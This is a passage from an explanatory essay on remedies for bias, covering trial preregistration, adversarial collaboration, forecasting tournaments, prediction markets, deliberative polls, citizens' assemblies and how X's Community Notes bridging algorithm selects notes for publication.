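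Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations. The later trials did not compare treatments with tougher alternatives, since 64% of them used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Riskier hypotheses are a less likely explanation here than in psychology, because nearly all the treatments in both periods had already done well in earlier studies. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more closely involved in running its trials. Because registration began for all the trials at the same time, the comparison can't separate its effect from anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design can't show cause.

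Trial registration is nevertheless one of the few remedies that have reached a whole profession, because researchers had little choice. A 1997 American law required many trials to be registered, and by 2005 leading medical journals refused to publish unregistered trials.

The benefits can also reach people who know nothing about the rules or about confirmation bias. Many doctors used to prescribe hormones to women after menopause because they believed this protected the heart. A later trial, part of the Women's Health Initiative, found that a common combination of hormones increased heart disease, and doctors then prescribed it much less. Kaplan and Irvin cite an economic model's estimate that the trial returned about $140 for each dollar spent on it.

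### Rivals who agree on a test

Preregistration holds researchers to a plan, but they may still plan a test that favors their view. In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree design the test together. They write down where their theories predict different results, agree on what each possible result would mean, and publish the findings jointly, often with a neutral colleague as referee. Bias can even help at the design stage, since each side has a strong motive to find flaws that would favor the other.

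The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration and took part in several such projects. In 2010, he and the economist Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness rises with income but levels off at about $75,000 a year. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth, who had asked people how they felt at random moments of the day, found that happiness kept rising with income. Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee, to test whether only unhappy people stop benefiting from more money.

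Their joint paper, published in 2023, found roughly that. Happiness stopped rising at an income of about $100,000 among the least happy fifth of people. It kept rising among the rest, and rose faster among the happiest. The questions in the 2010 survey didn't distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones, so the survey had in effect measured unhappiness. Killingsworth had missed the pattern because he had looked at averages. Each side accepted that it had been partly wrong.

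That is an unusually good outcome. Evidence on how often participants change their minds is mostly anecdotal, and Kahneman came to think that they seldom do. A large collaboration on theories of consciousness, published in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both leading theories, but supporters of each kept defending it. This may have been reasonable, since a prediction can fail because of a faulty assumption about the brain measurements rather than a faulty theory.

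But the method doesn't depend on anyone conceding, because other scientists can see which predictions failed and know that both sides accepted the test beforehand. The greater weakness is that both sides have to agree to take part, so someone who expects to lose can decline.

### Making exaggeration costly

Scientists can argue for years about what a result means, but a recorded forecast that gave a 90% chance to something that didn't happen is harder to argue about. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes competitions that keep such records to find out which people, teams or algorithms give the most accurate probabilities.

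Tournaments often use the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance of happening and a 10% chance of not happening. If it happens, her score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)², or 0.02. If it doesn't, her score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)², or 1.62. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% always scores 0.5.

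Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's expected score is lowest when she states the probability that the evidence supports. If the evidence supports a 70% chance and she says 70%, her expected score is 0.42. If she says 90% because she hopes the event will happen, it rises to 0.50. In general, stating a probability b when the evidence supports r adds 2(b − r)² to the expected score. The penalty for a mistake had the same form, c(b − r)², in an earlier section's simple model of valued beliefs, where c was close to zero for an ordinary voter. A tournament gives c a definite value, at least for people who care about their score.

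### What the Good Judgment Project found

The largest test of these methods began in 2011, when IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, invited five university groups to compete at forecasting world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the first two years of the winning group, the Good Judgment Project. The project's volunteers answered questions such as whether Italy's prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, would leave office before 2012, and could update their forecasts until the question closed.

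The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, and to receive training or not. The training took about 45 minutes. It covered overconfidence and confirmation bias, and taught people to average several estimates and to begin with a comparison class, meaning how often similar events had happened before. At the end of the first year, the researchers also put the best 2% of forecasters into elite teams of 12. These are the average Brier scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question:

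| Forecasters | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Working alone, trained in probability | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| In a team, trained in probability | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Elite teams | – | 0.19 |

Forecasters chose which questions to answer, but training and teamwork still helped after Mellers and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty. The training was a short course with a modest effect. Over the tournament's four years, trained people working alone scored between 6% and 12% better than untrained ones. This may be partly because training led people to update their forecasts more often, at least in the first year. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could record which lessons they had used, and those who used comparison classes tended to be more accurate. A module on political science showed no such benefit.

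Teamwork helped more than training, even though groups can also spread mistakes. Teammates shared articles and explained their reasoning, and those who commented more also forecast better. (A later section considers discussion among ordinary citizens.)

The elite teams did best, but their advantage is harder to interpret because the results don't separate the effects of ability, good teammates and extra work. Their members didn't fall back towards the average in the second year, as would be expected if they had merely been lucky in the first. But the researchers had also called them all "superforecasters" and put them in teams together, where they made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

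Forecasters in every group remained at least slightly overconfident. When they called an outcome certain soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70% of the time. But the researchers could see such errors in the scores, and could use the scores to decide whose forecasts to give more weight.

Judging forecasters takes many questions, because a good forecaster can do badly on any one of them. In September 2011, the tournament asked whether there would be a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged a very poor score of 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

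### Prediction markets

A prediction market makes exaggeration costly through trade instead of a score. People buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, $1 if the Republican wins an election and nothing otherwise. A price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. If that probability is right and an eager Republican pays 60 cents, she loses 30 cents on average to whoever sells to her. Her purchase pushes the price up, but better-informed traders can then profit by selling, which pushes it back down. The price can therefore be accurate even when most traders are biased, as long as enough others are ready to correct it.

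*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* describes a Good Judgment Project experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to prediction markets or to polls in which they stated probabilities. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But team polls were more accurate than the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the averages for systematic errors.

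*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) later compared team polls with a different kind of market, in which a computer is always ready to trade. The two methods were statistically tied. Choosing skilled forecasters mattered more than choosing a method. Small crowds of elite forecasters had Brier scores about 21% lower than crowds more than three times as large, whether they used polls or markets. The tie between methods is less certain for elite forecasters, because the researchers did not assign them at random.

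AI systems can now do much of this work too. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best AI forecasters roughly tied with ten professionals on the forecasting platform Metaculus.

### Where such rules stop working

All of these procedures need questions that evidence can settle. Forecasters can be scored on whether Berlusconi left office by a certain date, but not on whether Italy was better off without him. Many political arguments combine both kinds of question. Forecasters in a tournament could predict how many jobs a state will have a year after it raises the minimum wage. But nobody could directly observe how many jobs the state would have had otherwise, and scoring the forecasts would not settle how to weigh higher pay against lost jobs.

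Even on questions with clear answers, the tournament doesn't show how well the method works when forecasters strongly want a particular outcome. Most of the volunteers probably cared little about Italian cabinets, and Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy, not wishful thinking. A better test would be to ask committed partisans to forecast the results of their own party's policies.

The volunteers were also unusual. They needed a university degree and had to complete about two hours of tests to enter. Almost two-thirds had postgraduate training, and 83% were men. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports that they were more intelligent and knew more about politics than the general population. They received a fixed $150 or $250 a year however well they forecast, so their reward for accuracy was mainly a place on a leaderboard. This works for people who enjoy being right in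 public, but politicians and columnists who make a living from confident predictions have good reason to avoid being scored.

An institution can get people to follow its rules by making them a condition of something people want, as medical journals did with publication. A society could require government agencies to publish forecasts of what their programs will achieve, and later to publish how accurate those forecasts were. This would check the biases of a few thousand officials without having to train millions of citizens. An independent body would have to choose the questions, since agencies would tend to pick easy ones.

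The public must also trust the results. Someone like Ann, from the earlier example about distrust, could lose faith in a registered trial or a well-calibrated forecast because it contradicted her. The main Covid-19 vaccine trials registered in advance which outcomes they would measure, yet many people refused the vaccines. Doctors could act on the hormone trial for their patients by writing fewer prescriptions, but each person had to decide whether to believe the vaccine results.

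## Citizens checking one another: discussion groups, assemblies and Community Notes

Adversarial collaboration works because each scientist is good at finding flaws in the other's theory. Ordinary people may be able to do the same for one another whenever they argue. In *Why do humans reason?*, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber suggest that reasoning is mainly for persuading others and judging their arguments, a view they call the argumentative theory.

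This would explain why people are lenient with their own reasons and strict with other people's. Someone trying to persuade a friend can offer the first decent argument she thinks of, because the friend will point out any flaws. The friend has to be more careful, since a bad argument could mislead him. When she thinks alone, nobody objects, and thinking longer may only give her more weak arguments for what she already believes.

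If the theory is right, a biased reasoner needs someone who disagrees with her. Researchers can't easily test what reasoning evolved for, but they can test whether people reason better in groups than alone.

### The card task

Peter Wason, who devised the 2-4-6 puzzle, also invented a task with four cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other."

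Most people choose A alone, or A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule, while the 4 can't break it whatever is on its back.

When the psychologists Moshman and Geil set the task in 1998, 9% of people working alone got it right, compared with 75% of groups. Some groups probably found an answer that none of their members would have found alone, because if each person has a 9% chance of solving the task alone, a group of six has only a 43% chance (1 − 0.91^6) of including someone who can.

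Later experiments found smaller gains, from 9% to 50% in one and from 20% to 63% in another. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) replaced discussion with auctions, in which people had conflicting interests but learned about as much as in discussion. People apparently don't have to try to help each other, as long as they share information and find out when they are wrong.

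The main objection is that the card task has an answer one person can demonstrate to the rest of the group. A student who realizes that a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule can convince five others in a minute. No such demonstration can settle whether immigration is too high. Even on factual questions, listeners who distrust each other's sources may reject good arguments along with bad ones.

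### Groups that already agree

Discussion can also make people more extreme if they start on the same side. In 2005, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and two colleagues recruited residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. They discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups with others from their own city. Afterwards their views tended to be more extreme, even when they answered privately, and the members of each group disagreed less with one another.

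Sunstein calls this the law of group polarization. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes his two explanations. The first is that the group hears more arguments for one side than the other. Suppose there are ten good arguments on each side of a question, and a member of a liberal group knows four of the liberal ones and one of the conservative ones. After a discussion she may know nine liberal arguments and two conservative ones. She will probably become more liberal even if she weighs each argument fairly, unless she takes into account that a conservative group would have moved her the other way. The second explanation is that people compare themselves with the rest of the group and shift their views to fit in.

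### A weekend in Texas

A deliberative poll is designed to prevent both problems. The organizers invite a random sample of the public, so that people meet opponents as well as allies. They provide written arguments for and against each proposal, and moderators lead the discussions without revealing their own views. Participants give their final opinions in a confidential questionnaire instead of voting or trying to reach a consensus, which should reduce the pressure to conform.

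Fishkin and colleagues tried this in September 2019 at an event near Dallas called America in One Room. Over a long weekend, 526 registered American voters discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, and put questions to experts with opposing views. A control group of 844 voters answered the same questionnaires but did not attend.

On 26 of the 47 proposals, Democrats and Republicans began strongly opposed. By the end, the two parties' average positions were closer on 22 of these. By the researchers' count, the parties had come together significantly more than in the control group on 20. Some of the changes were very large:

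| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before they apply to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn child | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

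People who had started at 0 or 10 on the eleven-point scale moved towards the middle on all 26 proposals. Some of this was bound to happen, since they could not move further out, but they also moved significantly more than similar people in the control group. Participants also rated the other party more warmly. Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' average rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings hardly changed.

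Discussion probably mattered more than the briefing booklet. In earlier deliberative polls that separated the two, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. Participants might also have reasoned more carefully because they expected to explain their views to people who disagreed. That expectation can create what Kunda called an accuracy motive.

However, two parties can move closer together without getting closer to the truth, and many of these proposals have no provably right answer. The briefing materials or the experts might also have favored one side. On average, participants moved to the left on four of the five subjects but to the right on the economy, so any slant was not the same on every subject.

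The New York Times' *These 526 Voters Represent All of America* (2019) reports that most participants who were asked whether they had changed their minds said no. Some answered before the weekend was over, and someone whose support for a policy drops from 9 to 6 may not think of that as changing her mind.

### What lasted

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, questioned both groups again. They scored everyone's views on the 26 proposals from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but ten months later it had risen back to 4.01. Across all the topics, any lasting change seemed to disappear once the researchers compared participants with the control group. Participants' warmer feelings towards the other party had also faded.

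In October 2020, however, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% of the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this difference to a "civic awakening". Participants were following the campaign more closely, knew more about who controlled Congress, and were more likely to think their own opinions were worth hearing.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the participants were already 0.33 points more liberal than the control group before the weekend, a larger difference than the 0.27 points the weekend moved them. They were also better educated. Fishkin and colleagues adjusted for such differences and still found more support for Biden than expected, mainly among people with moderately liberal views. But they traced only about two percentage points of that extra support to opinions that changed over the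 weekend. Some of the remaining gap may exist because people willing to fly to Texas to talk politics differ from those who aren't.

### People outside the room

Even if the effects had lasted, they would have reached only the 526 participants. Fishkin and colleagues accept that reducing polarization would also require many people outside the sample to change.

Citizens' assemblies offer one way to reach them. Assembly members are also randomly selected citizens, but they meet over several weekends and agree on a recommendation, which other voters can take into account. Oregon has a smaller version, in which a panel of about two dozen voters spends several days studying a ballot measure and writes a page of findings that the state mails to every voter. Kristinn Már and John Gastil found in survey experiments that reading these findings made voters' factual beliefs about the measures more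 accurate. Voters may trust the panel because its members are people like themselves who aren't campaigning, although they can also learn from the page without trusting the panel very much.

In these experiments, the researchers showed people the findings, but a voter at home may throw the pamphlet away. Referendum results don't show how much assemblies influence the public either, because nobody knows how people would have voted without an assembly. In British Columbia, an assembly of about 160 citizens recommended a new voting system, and in 2005 nearly 58% of voters supported it, just short of the 60% it needed. In Ireland, an assembly recommended legalizing abortion, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in 2018.

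Another approach is to let far more people deliberate. Fishkin and colleagues have built a platform with an automated moderator where people meet online, which removes the cost of flights and hotels. It has already hosted 1,000 people in 104 small groups. Fishkin has also proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday when the whole country would discuss the issues before an election.

### How Community Notes chooses what to publish

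On the social media platform X, users check one another without meeting, through a program called Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes to correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. At first, X published a note if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. But raters tended to approve notes from their own political side and reject notes from the other, so a partisan majority could get its notes published.

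In February 2022, X switched to a "bridging" algorithm, which looks for notes that please people who usually disagree. It models each rating, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average of all ratings, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is once the other terms are accounted for. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, f_u, by the note's viewpoint, f_n. The algorithm estimates viewpoints from who has agreed with whom, without being told who is liberal or conservative. If a note suits a rater's viewpoint, the model already predicts that she will like it, so her approval adds little to i_n.

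Suppose the average rating is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and each rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1. If everyone on one side gives a note 1 and everyone on the other gives it 0, the model fits these ratings exactly with an i_n of 0.1 and an f_n of 0.5. If both sides give another note 0.9 on average, its i_n is 0.5 and its f_n is 0. X requires an i_n of at least 0.40, so it would publish only the second note. The first would not be published even if 90% of its raters came from the side that liked it, although the old majority rule would have allowed it.

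The real algorithm also makes it harder for a few enthusiastic raters to get a note published. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the algorithm works as if every note began with about nine ratings of zero. The second note in the example would therefore need 36 ratings before its score reached 0.40. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that met the other main conditions and found that a third had high enough ratings but too few of them.

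The switch may also have changed how people rate. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the months before and after the switch. Raters became less clearly divided into two opposing camps, and this was true even among those who took part in both periods. They also gave each other more negative ratings, but along less partisan lines. X had told raters about the new rule, so some may have realized that pleasing their own side was no longer enough. But other things were changing on the platform at the same time, and there was no control group.

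### Accurate but late

The notes that X publishes seem to be mostly accurate. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about Covid-19 vaccines accurate. Laprevotte also cites studies in which notes reduced the resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%.

But few notes are published, and those few appear late. X publishes about 9% of all notes, on average 26 hours after the original post, while Bertani and colleagues put the half-life of reposts at about six hours. Only about 13% of posts for which someone writes a note ever display one. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* describes research by the think tank Demos which found that notes were largely invisible to users during riots in Britain in the summer of 2024.

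Notes can therefore greatly reduce the sharing of individual posts but have almost no effect overall. Suppose a note halves all later sharing, but appears when 80% of the post's sharing is over, which is roughly what earlier studies found. The note then reduces the post's total sharing by 10%. If only 13% of posts with a proposed note display one, and these posts are otherwise typical, total sharing of posts with proposed notes falls by 1.3%. This fits another finding that Laprevotte cites, that introducing Community Notes reduced overall engagement with misinformation only slightly.

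Faster publication would help, but the algorithm still couldn't distinguish a slanted note from a true one that partisans refuse to accept, because both please one side and annoy the other. The program therefore works worst on the most divisive claims. *Community Notes* (2025) cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate which found that 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation never got enough agreement for X to publish them.

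Coordinated groups can exploit this need for agreement. In simulations, 5% to 20% of raters working together could suppress accurate notes they targeted. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence from its raters is stronger, on every measure, than the evidence for at least five notes that X has already published. In a test on past data, X's system would have published 39% more notes with this rule added. Notes that both systems published would typically have appeared about an hour sooner. But the rule would also have made it easier for a few accounts to get a bad note published, so some of the delay is needed for security.

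### Other platforms, and notes written by AI

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its professional fact-checking program in the United States and introduce community notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta has published only about 6% of proposed notes, according to Laprevotte. YouTube and TikTok have tried similar systems.

Meta also asked its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's policies, where it should avoid using notes outside the United States. In March 2026, the board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* expressed serious doubts that notes could do much against harmful misinformation, because they are slow to appear and few are published. The board advised against introducing them in countries in crisis or with a long history of organized disinformation networks. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, the company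 was still considering whether and where to expand.

Since July 2025, X has also let people use AI systems to write notes, which human volunteers rate like any others. This speeds up the writing, but the main shortage is ratings. If AI systems produce many more notes and the number of raters stays the same, each note will get fewer ratings and may wait even longer.

### What each method costs, and who has to take part

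An ordinary discussion takes only the participants' time. The America in One Room weekend cost about $3 million, or roughly $5,700 per voter. At that rate, a weekend for a million people would cost $5.7 billion. Online discussion should be far cheaper, but it still takes hours of each person's time. A community note takes seconds to read. Platforms don't pay the volunteers who write and rate notes, and nearly a million people had written or rated at least one on X by the end of 2024.

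Community Notes, the cheapest method, can handle only a narrow kind of question. A note can correct a false statistic but, like a forecasting score, can't settle a disagreement about values. An assembly can discuss both facts and values, and its members have time to hear from people whom the decision would affect. Small groups without a moderator do best when one member can prove the answer to the others. They also need real disagreement at the start, which friends talking about politics often lack.

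Like most training courses, these methods all depend on volunteers. The organizers in Texas called some voters up to four times to persuade them to come. Even so, voters who had never attended college made up 10% of the group, compared with 27% of registered voters. Community Notes has an advantage because only the writers and raters have to volunteer. A partisan who would never spend a weekend with her opponents may still read a note under a post she likes, but usually only if people on her own side have already approved it.
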